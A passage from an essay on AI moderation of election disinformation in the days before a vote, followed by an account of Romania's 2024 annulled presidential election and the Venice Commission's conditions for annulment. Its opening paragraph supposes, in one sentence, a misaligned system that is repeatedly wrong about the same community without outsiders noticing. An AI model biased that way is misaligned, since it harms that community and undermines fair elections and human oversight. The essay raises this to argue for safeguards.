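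But the calculation assumes that errors are accidental. A captured operator would choose whom to flag, and a misaligned system might be wrong about the same community every time. Outsiders couldn't detect either problem before Sunday. Even on X, they would not see Friday's Community Notes ratings until the polls opened. A note might not help in time either. In Li and Bakker's data, the notes that X displayed took a median of 5.9 hours to appear if people wrote them and 7.4 hours if the AI did. A note on a partisan scandal may never win support from both sides.

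The best compromise is probably to allow fast action only where it is limited and mostly reversible, and to require stronger evidence for removing accounts or sending counter-messages. Detection methods could stay secret until after the vote, as long as an outside body held the evidence and had a fixed date for publishing it. These safeguards would not fully repair a mistake, because a candidate can't get back attention lost on the last Friday before the vote.

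Romania faced a more drastic version of this choice in 2024, but a court made the decision, not an AI. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had used thousands of social media accounts to promote Călin Georgescu, who had won the first round of the presidential election. Fox News reported that one TikTok user had allegedly paid others more than $381,000 to promote him. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, although Romanians abroad had already begun voting.

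The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, then set out when a court may annul an election. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission urgent report on the cancellation of election results* (2025) lists the conditions: annulment must be a last resort, clearly established facts must show irregularities that may have changed the result, and the affected parties must be able to present evidence. Classified information alone should not be enough, according to Radio Romania International's *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (2025). The final report added that annulment must do less harm than accepting a flawed result. The Commission did not rule on the Romanian decision itself, but Ernst (2025), in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*, judged that the court had breached most of these principles.

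The court's defenders can argue that waiting might have let a covert campaign put a president in office, and that Romanians got to vote again in May 2025. In November 2026 the court's president said the ruling had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*). That month Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Two years after the ruling, the country still has no full official account of who interfered, how and on what scale. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) reports that each political camp has settled on its own explanation.
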